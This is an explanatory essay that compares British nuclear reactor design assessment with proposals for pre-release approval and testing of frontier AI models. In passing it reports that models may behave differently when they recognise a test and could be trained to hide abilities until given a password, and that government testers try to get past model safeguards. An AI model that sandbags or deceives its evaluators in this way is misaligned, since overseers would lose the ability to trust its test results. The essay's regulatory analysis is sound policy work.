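# Reactor design assessment as a model for approving frontier AI

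## How Britain assesses a reactor design before it has a site

Generic design assessment, or design assessment for short, is the voluntary process in which British regulators examine a nuclear reactor design separately from any application to build it at a particular site. The company that requests and pays for the assessment, usually the reactor's vendor, is called the requesting party. At the end, the regulators publish their judgement on whether the design is fit to build and run in Great Britain. The process began in 2007, and six designs have since received a positive result of some kind.

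Frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, raise a similar problem. One developer makes a model and thousands of organisations then use it, so it would be convenient to settle the common safety questions once, before release, and leave only the local ones for later. Whether that could work depends first on what the British process does, which is easy to overestimate. The law does not require a design assessment, and the assessment is not a licence, so a vendor who passes still has no permission to build anything.

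Three regulators share the work. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) regulates safety and security at nuclear sites throughout Great Britain. The Environment Agency, in England, and Natural Resources Wales regulate radioactive discharges and waste and protect the wider environment.

### Why the process exists

Anyone who wants to install a nuclear reactor in Britain must first hold a site licence from ONR, which covers one operator at one site. If the regulators first see the design in that licence application, they find its faults after the operator has chosen the land and raised much of the money. The government's 2006 Energy Review prompted them to start assessing designs before that stage. According to ONR's *Guidance to Requesting Parties on the Generic Design Assessment (GDA) process* (2024), experience with new plants had suggested that a standardised design with a safety case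 well advanced early in the project would shorten the regulators' work and spare a later operator a good deal of uncertainty. The Environment Agency's *World first as GE Vernova completes Step 2 generic design assessment* (2025) says the government asked how to "de-risk" new reactor projects.

Early assessment lets regulators influence a design while it is still on paper, when changes are much cheaper than after a supplier has made the heavy components. The vendor learns early whether British regulators have a fundamental objection to its product, and if it hopes to sell the same plant in several places, it answers the common questions once. Investors get a published expert opinion before they commit money to a site. The public also benefits, because the requesting party must publish its safety documents online, except for the commercial and security-sensitive parts, and respond to relevant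 comments.

The regulators will consider a reactor design only if a minister asks them in writing to assess it, so the vendor first applies to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero. The Environment Agency's *New nuclear power plants* explains that the choice of designs is a matter of national strategy and lies outside the regulators' responsibility. ONR still decides for itself whether to begin an assessment and whether to continue it. Before beginning, it waits until the vendor has agreed to cover ONR's costs and the governments concerned have given any assurances the vendor needs to export its reactor documents.

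### Three steps, with a gate between them

The first step, initiation, takes about twelve months on the regulators' indicative timetable and involves no assessment of the design. The regulators and the requesting party agree on what the assessment will cover and how far it will go, while ONR becomes familiar with the design. The requesting party also compares its documents with those British regulators expect, and proposes how to fill the gaps. The gaps can be large for a foreign design, because British nuclear safety law sets goals more than it prescribes rules. The duty is to reduce risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", and documents written to satisfy another country's code will seldom demonstrate that on their own.

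Fundamental assessment, the second step, takes roughly another twelve months. The regulators study the vendor's claims about the design, and the methods, codes and standards behind them, looking for "showstoppers", flaws that could rule the design out of Britain. Detailed assessment follows and takes about twenty-four months. The regulators examine the evidence to check whether the vendor has applied the methods it described and whether the results support its claims. ONR may run its own calculations on selected points or commission its own research, but the vendor must still make its own case.

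That adds up to four years if the documents arrive on time. They often do not, and ONR regards a vendor's failure to supply good documents promptly as the largest risk to finishing an assessment.

ONR holds a readiness review between steps. It checks whether the requesting party has properly finished the last step, can supply what the next one needs, and has enough capable people. ONR must also be ready itself. Before the review, the requesting party must assess its own readiness, with a formal internal challenge, and give ONR the result. Work on every topic must reach the end of a step before work on any topic moves to the next, so a requesting party with excellent civil engineering but late accident analysis has to wait. If ONR needs to defer a step and the requesting party will not accept the delay, the assessment stops.

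Since 2019 a vendor has been able to stop or pause after the second step, an option the regulators introduced with small reactors and immature designs in mind. In May 2026 they changed the process again. Under ONR's *Improving design assessment for new nuclear power stations*, initiation is now a separate activity that a vendor can run alongside informal early advice. The regulators are also tightening the entry conditions for the two later steps, because they have found that assessment goes fastest when the design is stable and all the documents are ready on the first day. They plan to have a single framework by spring 2027, with one joint decision on the design instead of separate ones.

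In the same statement, the regulators acknowledge that some companies now skip design assessment and apply directly for a site licence. During licensing, ONR then has to reach roughly the confidence that the second step would have given it. Design assessment is optional, and vendors use it when it saves them trouble later.

### Twenty-two topics, read by sample

A full assessment by ONR typically covers twenty-two technical topics. These include parts of the design itself, such as fuel and core, structural integrity, chemistry, electrical engineering, and control and instrumentation. Several other topics deal with what might go wrong, including fault studies, internal and external hazards, severe accidents, and probabilistic safety analysis, which estimates how likely different chains of failure are. The assessment also covers human factors, management and quality assurance, security, radioactive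 waste and decommissioning.

ONR is reluctant to assess part of a design on its own. If a vendor asks for an opinion on its control system alone, ONR will decline, saying that it cannot judge such a system without the plant around it and is in no position to certify parts that might be used in many different applications. If a vendor of a plant with several reactor modules asks for an assessment of just one, ONR may agree, but it will withhold its fullest endorsement until it has also looked at how the modules affect one another. ONR requires an assessment to be "meaningful". In practice, the scope must include everything ONR needs to make a reasoned judgement, and the design must be mature enough that ONR does not end up helping to design it.

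The inspectors read a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. ONR's principles describe the nuclear version as a logical and hierarchical set of documents with a clear trail from claims, through arguments, to evidence. In a simplified example, a vendor claims that the core will stay under water if the largest coolant pipe breaks. It argues that the reactor has two independent injection systems and that either would suffice. Its evidence includes flow calculations, tests on a scale rig, reliability records for the pumps, and an analysis of whether one fire or flood could disable both systems. Each link can fail separately. For example, the pumps may be reliable, but the argument still fails if both systems draw on the same power supply.

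There is no site yet, so the vendor sets the "stated conditions" by assuming one. It specifies the earthquake strength, weather extremes and population density that the design must allow for, preferably with enough margin to cover a range of real sites. ONR calls these assumptions the generic site envelope, and its eventual judgement holds only for sites within that envelope. The "system" must be defined just as precisely, so the safety case must exactly match the design set out in a frozen list of documents called the design reference.

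Nobody at ONR reads the whole safety case. Inspectors review the top-level claims and arguments broadly, then sample in depth, mostly where a weakness would have the gravest consequences, with some samples from less important areas or from places where the risks look poorly controlled. They expand and adjust the sample based on what they find. Sampling saves effort, and a fault in one chapter may also point to a bad practice that affects the others. ONR tells the vendor what it intends to sample, but warns that the vendor must get the unsampled parts right too. The method depends on the whole case existing and on the same disciplined process having produced all of it, so ONR examines the vendor's quality control during initiation, well before it studies the design.

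ONR assesses security differently from safety. It reasons that the numerical risk estimates that suit a pump failure do not suit a thief or saboteur, who is intelligent and plans. It therefore does not use the "as low as reasonably practicable" test in its security decisions and judges the vendor's plans against a threat that the government defines.

### What comes out at the end

ONR can reach one of four decisions at the end of the third step. The fullest is a design acceptance confirmation, which means ONR is confident, based on the generic safety and security cases, that the design could be built and operated acceptably safely and securely on a site inside the envelope. The confirmation comes with assessment findings, which are matters ONR leaves for the future site licensee to resolve. The Environment Agency issues a counterpart, a statement of design acceptability, after a public consultation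 on its preliminary findings.

An interim confirmation expresses much the same confidence but lists significant, solvable problems that must be solved before construction. ONR grants one only when the vendor has a credible plan for each problem. If ONR finds a significant and unacceptable shortfall, it issues no confirmation and publishes its conclusions, and the vendor may submit further work.

The remaining output is a statement, which goes to vendors who stop after the second step or who complete all three but leave something important out of scope. In it, ONR indicates how confident it is so far and where it would need to look further. Even an entirely favourable statement can fall well short of a confirmation, because the regulators may not yet have examined the detailed evidence.

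When a licensee brings a confirmed design to a real site and relies on the earlier work, ONR does not reassess the parts of the safety case it has already assessed. But if the vendor or licensee changes something the earlier judgement relied on, ONR may reopen that part and anything else the change affects. A confirmation lasts ten years, the same interval at which British licensees must review the safety of their existing plants. New information during that time can oblige ONR to consider whether the confirmation still holds. To renew it, the vendor reviews its whole safety case as an operator would, and may have to improve the design if improvements have become reasonably practicable since the confirmation.

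A confirmation is not legally binding, though, and ONR may refuse a site licence for a design it has confirmed or grant one for a design that has never been through the process. Even with a licence, the licensee cannot start construction until ONR agrees to let it past a hold point. The operator also needs environmental permits and planning permission, according to ONR's *Generic Design Assessment (GDA) of new nuclear power stations*. The law also requires a decision called justification, in which a minister rules on whether a new type of reactor is acceptable in principle given the radiation it involves. The nuclear industry's trade body often applies for this decision because it does not belong to a particular vendor and anyone may rely on it, as World Nuclear News' *Regulatory justification for Rolls‑Royce SMR* explains.

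The value of a confirmation therefore depends on whether the regulators will stand by their published judgement. Vendors have paid for years of scrutiny, which suggests that they trust the regulators to do so.

### The record since 2007

Four designs entered the first round in 2007, and the vendors of two withdrew part-way. ONR's *Assessment of reactors* lists four full confirmations to date, the last in February 2022. Since then, two small reactor designs have finished with statements instead of full confirmations, and others have joined the process.

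| Design | Vendor | Stage or result | Construction in Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK EPR | EDF and Areva | Full confirmation, December 2012 | Under way at Hinkley Point C and Sizewell C |
| AP1000 | Westinghouse | Full confirmation, March 2017 | None |
| UK ABWR | Hitachi-GE | Full confirmation, December 2017 | None |
| UK HPR1000 | General Nuclear System | Full confirmation, February 2022 | None |
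| BWRX-300 | GE Vernova Hitachi | Statement after two steps, December 2025 | None |
| SMR-300 | Holtec | Statement after two steps, March 2026 | None |
| Rolls-Royce SMR | Rolls-Royce SMR | In detailed assessment | Planned for Anglesey |
| Natrium | TerraPower | In initiation since June 2026 | None |
| Xe-100 | X-energy | Government request, September 2026 | None |

Of the four designs confirmed so far, one is under construction in Britain and none has generated electricity there. A design assessment removes only one of a project's risks, and other risks, not the regulators, stopped the remaining three. Plans for the AP1000 at Moorside in Cumbria and the UK ABWR at Wylfa on Anglesey collapsed over money, and the UK HPR1000, intended for Bradwell in Essex, has never reached construction. The length of an assessment can also vary widely. The AP1000's took ten years, including a pause of several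 years.

The BWRX-300 took the shorter route, which began in January 2024 and ended in December 2025 with no fundamental shortfall found on safety, security or the environment. The Environment Agency's *GE Vernova Hitachi’s BWRX-300 completes Generic Design Assessment* attributes the speed to a complete set of documents at the start of the second step and to parallel work by regulators in the United States and Canada. The Environment Agency still had a formal concern about how the plant would separate different kinds of radioactive waste, and it warned that the design might have to change if the vendor could not defend its proposals. It also thought the vendor had overestimated the radioactivity in the cooling circuit, and therefore the expected discharges. The regulators would need to carry out further detailed assessment before safety-significant construction could begin. The Holtec SMR-300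 assessment also ended without a confirmation; the Environment Agency's *Holtec’s SMR-300 completes Generic Design Assessment* announces only two statements.

More designs are following them. Natrium, from the American company TerraPower, began initiation on 5 June 2026, according to the Environment Agency's *New nuclear power stations*. Three months later the government asked the regulators to assess the Xe-100, a gas-cooled high-temperature reactor, according to World Nuclear News' *UK regulators to begin Xe-100 design assessment* (2026).

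Only the Rolls-Royce SMR, a 470-megawatt pressurised water reactor, is now on course for a full confirmation. No regulator anywhere had examined the design before. According to Rolls-Royce SMR's *GDA process*, it entered initiation in April 2022 and fundamental assessment a year later, and has been in detailed assessment since 31 July 2024. ONR then expected the whole assessment to take 57 months and finish in December 2026. That date now looks unattainable, because the Environment Agency does not decide on a design until it has consulted the public, and in July 2026 its *Regulating modular nuclear reactors* (2026) put the launch of that consultation in February 2027. The assessment is voluntary, so the company has been able to sign a contract before the regulators decide. The contract is with Great British Energy – Nuclear, the state body that runs the small reactor programme. The Construction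 Index's *Skanska SMR safety component demonstrator for Rolls-Royce* puts first power from Anglesey in the mid-2030s.

### The American and Canadian versions

Early design reviews carry different legal weight in other countries. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can certify a reactor design through a formal rule, which makes the design part of federal regulations. When a company later applies to build the reactor, it can cite the rule. Opponents cannot reopen the settled questions in the licensing hearing, and the Commission itself may revisit them only on narrow grounds. Canada's Nuclear Safety Commission, by contrast, offers an optional review in which it tells a vendor whether its design seems likely to meet Canadian requirements and whether there is any fundamental barrier to licensing it. This review does not certify the design, and its conclusions do not bind the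 Commission when it considers a licence application.

Britain's design assessment falls between the Canadian and American versions. It is closer to Canada's in law and closer to the American one in the depth of the work, and the reforms of 2026 don't change that. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, British regulators, unlike the Americans, are adapting an existing framework of principles to advanced reactors rather than creating a new licensing regime for them. A regulator applying any of the three versions to AI would be choosing how firmly to bind itself to its own findings. A binding certificate is worth more to the holder but does more damage if the reviewers were wrong.

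### What a frontier model is, and what a safety case for one would claim

A frontier model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model responds to an input. The weights are random at the start of training. The developer then runs an enormous quantity of text, computer code and often images through the model. At each step the model predicts the next fragment, and a program measures the error and adjusts all the weights slightly to make a similar error less likely. After many repetitions the model can continue almost any text plausibly, and it has learned grammar, facts, programming and some ability to reason. The engineers choose the data, the size of the model and the training method, but they do not specify the resulting abilities, some of which surprise them.

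Further training turns this raw predictor into a product. Developers show the model examples of good answers. People or other models grade its responses, and developers adjust the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. They also give it problems with checkable solutions, such as programs that must pass a test, and strengthen the patterns that led to success. At this stage, developers also train the model to refuse dangerous requests. All of this training changes the same file of weights, so there is no separate safety component that an inspector could remove and examine.

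Customers usually use a deployed system, which combines the model with instructions, tools, memory, filters and monitoring, rather than the model alone. The instructions might tell the model to act as a legal assistant, and the tools might let it search the web, run programs or send email. The filters are often smaller models that block certain requests or answers. The same model can do much more harm with access to a company's servers than in a chat window with no tools.

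Developers also release models in stages. Employees usually use a model before outsiders do, and this internal deployment can include tasks as consequential as writing the developer's own software. Selected testers may get access next, followed by the public. Public access is most often through the developer's servers, where the developer can monitor how people use the model and change or withdraw it. Some developers instead publish the weights, which lets anyone copy the model and retrain it on their own machines, and the developer cannot recall it.

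A safety case for such a system would be structured like one for a reactor. Its top claim might be that offering this system to business customers, with these tools and filters, does not raise the risk of a major cyberattack above a stated level. Several arguments could support that claim. The simplest is that the model lacks the skill to help an attacker much, and the evidence would be its results on hacking tasks when experts help it perform at its best. The developer of a more capable model could not argue this, and would have to argue instead that its safeguards work because filters catch harmful requests, hired attackers failed to get round them, and monitoring would reveal abuse in time. If the model can act on its own for long periods, the case must also cover what it might do without a malicious user. That would require evidence about the model's tendencies and about the controls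 that would contain it if those tendencies proved harmful.

Each of these arguments can be doubted for a different reason. Tests of ability can understate what a model can do if the testers are unskilled or rushed. Evidence about safeguards concerns adversaries who adapt, and ONR, which has much longer experience, declines to put numbers on adversaries. Evidence about a model's tendencies comes mostly from tests, and a model may respond differently when a test is recognisable as a test.

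These difficulties stem from a difference in the design documents. An engineer can see from a reactor's drawings what each part is for, and can use well-established physics to calculate how it will behave under untested conditions. A model's weights are as exact as a drawing, but researchers can so far read only a little of what they encode. The developer must therefore rely much more on observed behaviour, and a reviewer who samples the case has a weaker basis for drawing conclusions about the rest of it.

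## The case for requiring approval before a frontier model is released

A British design assessment can be voluntary because a compulsory step, the site licence, follows it. Most countries require no such step for frontier models, so a developer could still release a model immediately after a damning assessment.

Advocates of approval regulation want developers to be required to get approval before releasing a frontier model. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) describes a regime in which a firm may not sell a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator has seen tests showing that it is safe and has given explicit permission. The United States already regulates new aircraft and medicines this way. In 2023 the idea had influential supporters in AI too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke to the Senate in favour of risk assessments before deployment. Jason Matheny, who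 runs the research organisation RAND, told senators that the country needed a licensing regime, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed one.

### Why ask before release

Salvador doubts that making frontier AI developers pay for the damage they cause would discipline them effectively. This is the usual way to deal with careless manufacturers, and it requires no new agency and leaves each firm free to find the cheapest way of being safe. But a large enough disaster would bankrupt the company long before it had compensated the victims, so the threat of having to pay cannot reflect the full harm. A victim would also have to prove negligence, which is hard when even the developer cannot fully explain the model's behaviour. And a firm that follows standard industry practice is unlikely to be found liable, so it has little reason to invent better practice.

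The history of medicines shows how people can be harmed when a product's safety is checked only after its release. In 1937 the American company S.E. Massengill began selling a liquid version of a common antibacterial drug. It had checked the liquid's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not whether it was poisonous. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a toxic chemical used in antifreeze, and more than a hundred people died. The next year Congress made firms submit evidence of safety before they could sell a new drug. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists and recovered the remaining 234 gallons, but nobody could retrieve a model's weights once a thief or the developer had put them online.

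Governments have often waited for a disaster before acting. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, point out that the United States created its aviation regulator in response to a mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon in 1956. They argue that waiting may not be an option with AI, because a society might not recover from losing control of a system more intelligent than people.

Developers also know far more about their models than anyone else. They run the tests, choose which results to publish, and see failures that the public never hears about. A regulator who can only request information has to know what to request. If the law requires approval, the developer must persuade the regulator before it can sell the model.

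Competition makes the problem worse. Each developer wants to be the first to release a very valuable product, and careful testing takes time that a rival may not take. Salvador cites a Washington Post report from July 2024 in which OpenAI employees said the company had pressed its safety team to rush its tests to meet a launch date. A rule that binds every developer reduces the advantage of rushing. It may also encourage honesty with the regulator, because a frontier model loses its lead within about a year and its developer will soon need approval for another. Boeing needs new approvals much less often, and Salvador thinks this may explain why it was willing to mislead its regulator about the 737 MAX.

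The workload also looks manageable. Training a frontier model cost about a hundred million dollars in 2024, so few firms could attempt it, and a regulator would have far fewer models to review than the roughly 30,000 medical products the FDA oversees. It could study each frontier model closely and leave the rest of the industry alone.

Salvador argues against relying on rules for how hospitals, banks and police forces use a model, because a thief can take the weights before anyone has built an application, such rules would miss the developer's internal deployment, and sector regulators lack the access to judge a model's safety.

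Of these reasons, only the claim that some harms are too large to repair specifically supports requiring approval before release. Secrecy alone would justify compulsory disclosure, and competition would justify any common rule, such as a minimum period of testing. The case for approval therefore depends on how likely irreparable harms are and whether a regulator's tests could detect the danger in time.

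### Licensing release and licensing development

The best-known early proposal, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), had 24 authors from universities, policy institutes and AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It based its argument partly on two problems with frontier models. First, dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, during training or long after release. For example, users discovered that some models solve problems much better when asked to reason step by step. Second, safeguards are unreliable because attackers keep finding new ways around them.

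A model's abilities also spread beyond its developer. Training a model costs far more than running it, so many more people can misuse a model than could make one. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted them on several websites.

Anderljung and colleagues wanted governments first to support the development of safety standards and to learn more about the industry through reporting duties, audits and protection for whistleblowers. To make developers follow the standards, a government could encourage voluntary certification or let a supervisory authority fine those who break the rules. Fines come only after a breach, however, and for the riskiest activities they suggested that a government might require a licence. They distinguished two points at which it could do so.

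A deployment licence would work like the approval of a medicine. A developer would need one before releasing a model widely, and would keep it only while complying with the safety standards. These would include a thorough assessment of dangerous abilities, scrutiny by outside experts, safeguards that match the assessed risk, and monitoring after release.

A development licence would apply earlier. Anderljung and colleagues thought it might also be needed, because thieves can steal a model before its release and developers already use unreleased models internally and give them to paid testers. A developer might also never release a model, and instead use it to produce inventions for sale. To get this licence, a developer might have to protect its weights against theft, keep a register of safety incidents, and assess the risks before each new training run. Requiring permission this early is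 unusual but has precedents. In the United States, builders of experimental aircraft need a special certificate to test them, and most people who handle certain dangerous germs and toxins must register with the government and accept inspections.

In their proposal, Anderljung and colleagues thought that requiring a licence could be too burdensome for the models of 2023, and warned that premature rules might entrench poor practices. They also acknowledged that nobody yet had a comprehensive set of tests for dangerous abilities. Models have become much more capable since, which strengthens the case for a licence. But a licensing authority's decisions can only be as good as its tests, and more capable models do not make those tests more comprehensive.

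### A full approval process, step by step

Salvador designs the approval system that such a licence would need. His main model is the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) certification of aircraft, in which the manufacturer and the regulator agree on what the manufacturer must prove about a new type of aeroplane and how to prove it. He borrows some details from the FDA. He treats nuclear power as a warning, because approval regulation held back innovation in that industry. He imagines a new agency, the Federal AI Administration, which would approve models and inspect the data centres that train and run them.

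The developer first reports how much computing it plans to use. The full process applies to models that need more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, a threshold taken from a 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The agency can also apply it to a slightly smaller model if the model's design is unusual. No known model had crossed the threshold when the scheme appeared, though by outside estimates several have since.

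A developer above the threshold must obtain a training authorisation before it starts training. The application describes the model, its data, its intended use, the training timetable and the safety measures. It must also show that the data centres are secure enough for a model of that value. The developer must predict how well the model will perform at several points during training, with a margin of error for each. A board of officials and independent experts checks the reasoning.

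These predictions are the most original part of the scheme. A developer that predicts too much ability has to pay for precautions it does not need, and one that predicts too little may have its training interrupted by the agency. At each point the developer saves a copy of the unfinished model and tests it. If the results fall outside the margin, the developer must make new predictions and may have to tighten security. If a model a third of the way through training already matched the best in the world, the board could order a pause.

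While training continues, the agency and the developer write the documents that will govern the final decision. The agency is mainly responsible for the certification basis, which lists the requirements the model must meet. The developer writes most of the certification plan, which specifies the tests that will show whether the model meets them. Salvador has in mind requirements about as precise as those for aircraft. A twin-engined airliner, for example, must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2 per cent once it is 400 feet above the runway, and its emergency lights must work for ten minutes after a crash landing. Regulators set extra conditions for novel designs, including 32 for the Airbus A380.

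No comparable list exists for AI, and he does not try to write one. He asks for testable requirements that together cover every serious danger, but recognises that these aims conflict. A list of exact scores may look reassuring and still miss something important. He therefore suggests that early lists rely more on broad principles, which would bring them closer to the goals British nuclear inspectors apply.

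The developer then runs the planned tests on the finished model, using techniques that bring out its worst behaviour. Where a requirement is too abstract for a single test, the developer combines several results in a structured argument, much like a safety case. The agency has full access to the model, and its staff observe some tests and repeat a sample of others. Unlike ONR, the agency might keep secret which tests it will repeat, which Salvador suggests as a precaution against deception.

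If the model falls short, the developer can offer more evidence, change the model, or narrow its intended use. Changing the model means repeating many of the tests, so narrowing its use may be cheaper. If the board is satisfied, it issues a deployment card that lists the required safeguards and the permitted uses, and any other use is illegal.

After release, the agency and the developer must test the model again as people find better ways to draw out its abilities. The developer must also report harmful incidents and tell the agency when it plans to retrain the model to fix a safety problem, though it can usually keep the model on sale meanwhile. Inspectors visit the developer's premises, and the agency can suspend or revoke the approval. The approval has no fixed expiry date, because Salvador expects newer models to replace the approved one before renewal would matter.

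| Stage | Salvador's approval process | Reactor design assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Compulsory above a computing threshold | Voluntary, at a minister's written request |
| Before the product exists | Training authorisation | The whole assessment |
| Standard | A certification basis written for the model | Broad principles, with risk as low as reasonably practicable |
| Evidence | Planned tests, some repeated by the agency | A safety case, read by sample |
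| Favourable result | Deployment card, without which release is illegal | Design acceptance confirmation, which is not legally binding |
| What follows | Further tests, incident reports and inspections | Assessment findings, a site licence and hold points |
| Duration | No fixed expiry | Ten years |

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can finish its assessment before anyone builds the reactor, whereas the AI agency would make its main decision about a model that already exists. Salvador's proposal therefore also needs the training authorisation.

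He chose aircraft partly for their safety record, and counts only two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024. This figure makes the certification process look better than it is, because it leaves out the 346 people who died when two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019. The FAA had certified the type, and Boeing later agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion over a charge that it had conspired to defraud the agency. The period also ends before the January 2025 collision over Washington that killed 67 people, although that accident is weaker evidence about aircraft design. Even so, commercial flight is very safe. Certification deserves some of the credit, as do decades of accident investigation, which AI does not yet have.

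### Five obstacles

Salvador grades twelve difficulties and calls five of them deep, meaning that approval regulation cannot succeed without much more work on them.

One problem is that a developer could secretly use a model that was never approved. It could get one model approved and release another, or copy a newly trained model and use it inside the company. It could even train a model to hide its abilities until someone enters a password. Volkswagen did something similar with 11 million diesel vehicles, whose software reduced emissions only during laboratory tests. The proposed remedies include hardware that records what a data centre has trained, identity numbers for models, and protection and rewards for whistleblowers. A Volkswagen employee eventually told regulators the truth, against his supervisors' instructions. These measures would make getting caught more likely, but they are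 better suited to detecting a large training run than the secret use of a model the company already has.

Another obstacle is deciding what to require. The FAA has learned from decades of accidents what to require of an aeroplane. An AI regulator would have to imagine most of the dangers, and would be tempted to assume that future harms will resemble past ones. Safeguards that pass their separate tests might also fail together. Salvador offers no solution beyond early and sustained research, and he considers this problem perhaps the most serious threat to the whole idea.

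Even with a good list, it would still be hard to prove that a model satisfies it. He points to growing research on testing at companies, universities and government institutes, but accepts that the methods are not yet reliable enough. Regulators of space launches can require that the expected number of casualties stay below 0.0001, but nobody can calculate that figure for a frontier model. The missing numbers trouble him less than the unreliable tests, and he notes a proposal that any risk that is not plainly unacceptable be reduced as low as reasonably practicable, as ONR requires of reactors.

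The computing threshold will also become less useful. When Salvador wrote, the computing needed for a given level of performance was halving about every eight months, and chips were getting cheaper. He cites a projection that abilities that cost more than $150 million to produce in 2024 would cost $1 million by 2028. If the threshold stays where it is, some dangerous models will fall below it, while many more firms will be able to cross it. Lowering it would catch those models but add to the agency's workload, and raising it would reduce the workload but miss more dangerous models. He proposes several tiers of scrutiny and a threshold the agency can move. These changes would help, but they weaken one of the original arguments for approval, that there would be few models to review.

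The last obstacle is delay, which worries him mainly because the United States might lose its lead over China. His scheme saves time by having the tests planned during training and letting the developer submit results as they arrive. He also expects the agency to get faster with practice, as the FDA did when it cut its median review time for new drugs from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022. But that improvement took four decades, and 11 months is still long for an industry where, by his own account, no lead lasts more than a year.

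His answers are strongest where regulators can adapt existing tools, such as inspections and rewards for informants, and weakest on what to test and how to trust the result. Any form of safety review would have much the same trouble with those two questions, but the stakes are higher when approval is compulsory, because a mistaken refusal keeps a useful product off the market and a mistaken approval gives a dangerous one the government's endorsement.

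### Whether American courts would allow it

Any American licensing law would probably face a challenge in court. Mark and Scher consider a regime in which developers need permission to train a model, publish its weights, or offer access to it. They conclude that the First Amendment's protection of speech probably covers the algorithms behind a model and the text that people produce with it, but probably not the weights. They also conclude that it would not give the model speech rights of its own.

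There is little legal precedent. In the 1990s the researcher Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule requiring him to get a licence before exporting an encryption program he had written as academic work. A district court treated his software as speech. As Mark and Scher read it, the appeals court's decision did not extend that protection to object code, the version of a program that instructs a machine rather than a human reader. A model's weights resemble object code in this respect, but the decision does not bind other courts.

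Even if a court found that the First Amendment applied, they expect approval regulation to survive. American judges distrust prior restraints, which stop expression before it happens, but they tolerate some administrative versions if the procedure protects applicants from arbitrary refusal. A law that let the government classify AI research as secret would be harder to defend. Courts would presume it unconstitutional unless the government could show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

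Mark and Scher see administrative law as the bigger obstacle to approval. The Supreme Court requires an agency to have clear authority from Congress before it decides questions of major economic or political importance, so they think Congress would have to pass a new law. The agency would then have to write detailed rules, and the usual procedures may be too slow to keep up with AI. They see little risk from due process claims by developers, as long as the law states what entitlement a developer has to build a model and when that entitlement begins.

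No court has tested this analysis against a licensing law for frontier models. It also comes from people sympathetic to strict controls. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of AI that surpasses human intelligence. Still, the analysis suggests that free speech protections alone would not rule out a licence, and that Congress would need to let the agency revise its requirements quickly.

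### The nearest existing laws

The European Union's AI Act gives a regulator strong powers over general-purpose models but does not require prior approval. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of Salvador's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents.

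These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can demand documents, examine a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer that has met its duties can release a model without the Commission's permission. If the Commission has doubts, it must act on them, whereas under approval regulation the model would stay off the market until the developer had resolved them.

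China comes closer to requiring approval in advance. Since August 2023, companies that offer the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion have had to complete a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. In practice, the company submits its own test results, and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, reviews them and may test the service before it launches. Legally, this is a filing, but it works much like an approval because the company is not supposed to open the service to the public until it has finished the process.

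The Chinese process covers less than Salvador's would, though. It applies only to services for the public in mainland China, so a company can train a model and use it internally without filing. The tests also focus on the service's output, especially politically forbidden content, discrimination and breaches of other people's rights. A model could pass them without anyone determining whether it could evade its developer's control or help an attacker break into a power grid.

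## The case for review without a government licence

Many people want outsiders to examine frontier models before release but do not want a government to have the power to block the release. They mainly favour either having government specialists test a model by agreement with its developer, or having private organisations check the developer's safety claims, with the state at most deciding which organisations are qualified. The two approaches are compatible, and some people support both.

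### Testing by agreement

The UK AI Security Institute began work in 2023 and is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), sits within the Commerce Department's standards agency. Developers give both bodies access to their models voluntarily. Neither is a regulator, and neither can demand access to a model or stop its release.

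Both institutes can receive more access and information than a customer would. A developer may let them use a model before launch, usually on its own servers so that the weights stay with the company. It may also supply a version without safeguards, because when a model refuses a question about nerve agents, testers learn little about whether it could answer. Developers have sometimes explained how their filters work when the institutes were testing the safeguards.

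The testers concentrate on dangers that governments know more about than companies do, especially cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. They ask the model expert-level questions, give it long tasks in simulated computer networks, and try to write prompts that get past its safeguards. The British institute also studies whether a model might evade human control. The institutes don't pass or fail a model. They report the results privately to the developer, ideally in time for it to act on them, and publish some of them without the sensitive details.

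This arrangement has led developers to fix flaws. In September 2025 OpenAI said that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. Anthropic said the same month that it had redesigned part of its filters because of the two institutes' attacks on them. Both accounts come from companies that benefit from looking cooperative and had their own reasons to fix these faults. Neither account describes a developer yielding to an institute's objection to a release.

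Such testing appeals to supporters because it can start without a new law. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, and the legal scholar Kevin Frazier have proposed a voluntary scheme run through CAISI. Lawfare describes the scheme as a chance for the government to "kick the tires".

### The White House framework

In 2026 the White House tried to turn occasional testing into a regular procedure. In April Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company withheld it from the public and gave it first to selected partners so they could repair their defences. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which gave several agencies sixty days to design a voluntary review for developers.

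The review begins with classified tests of a model's hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide whether the model is a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask for this decision while the model is still in development. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days. The developer and the government also choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early to strengthen their defences.

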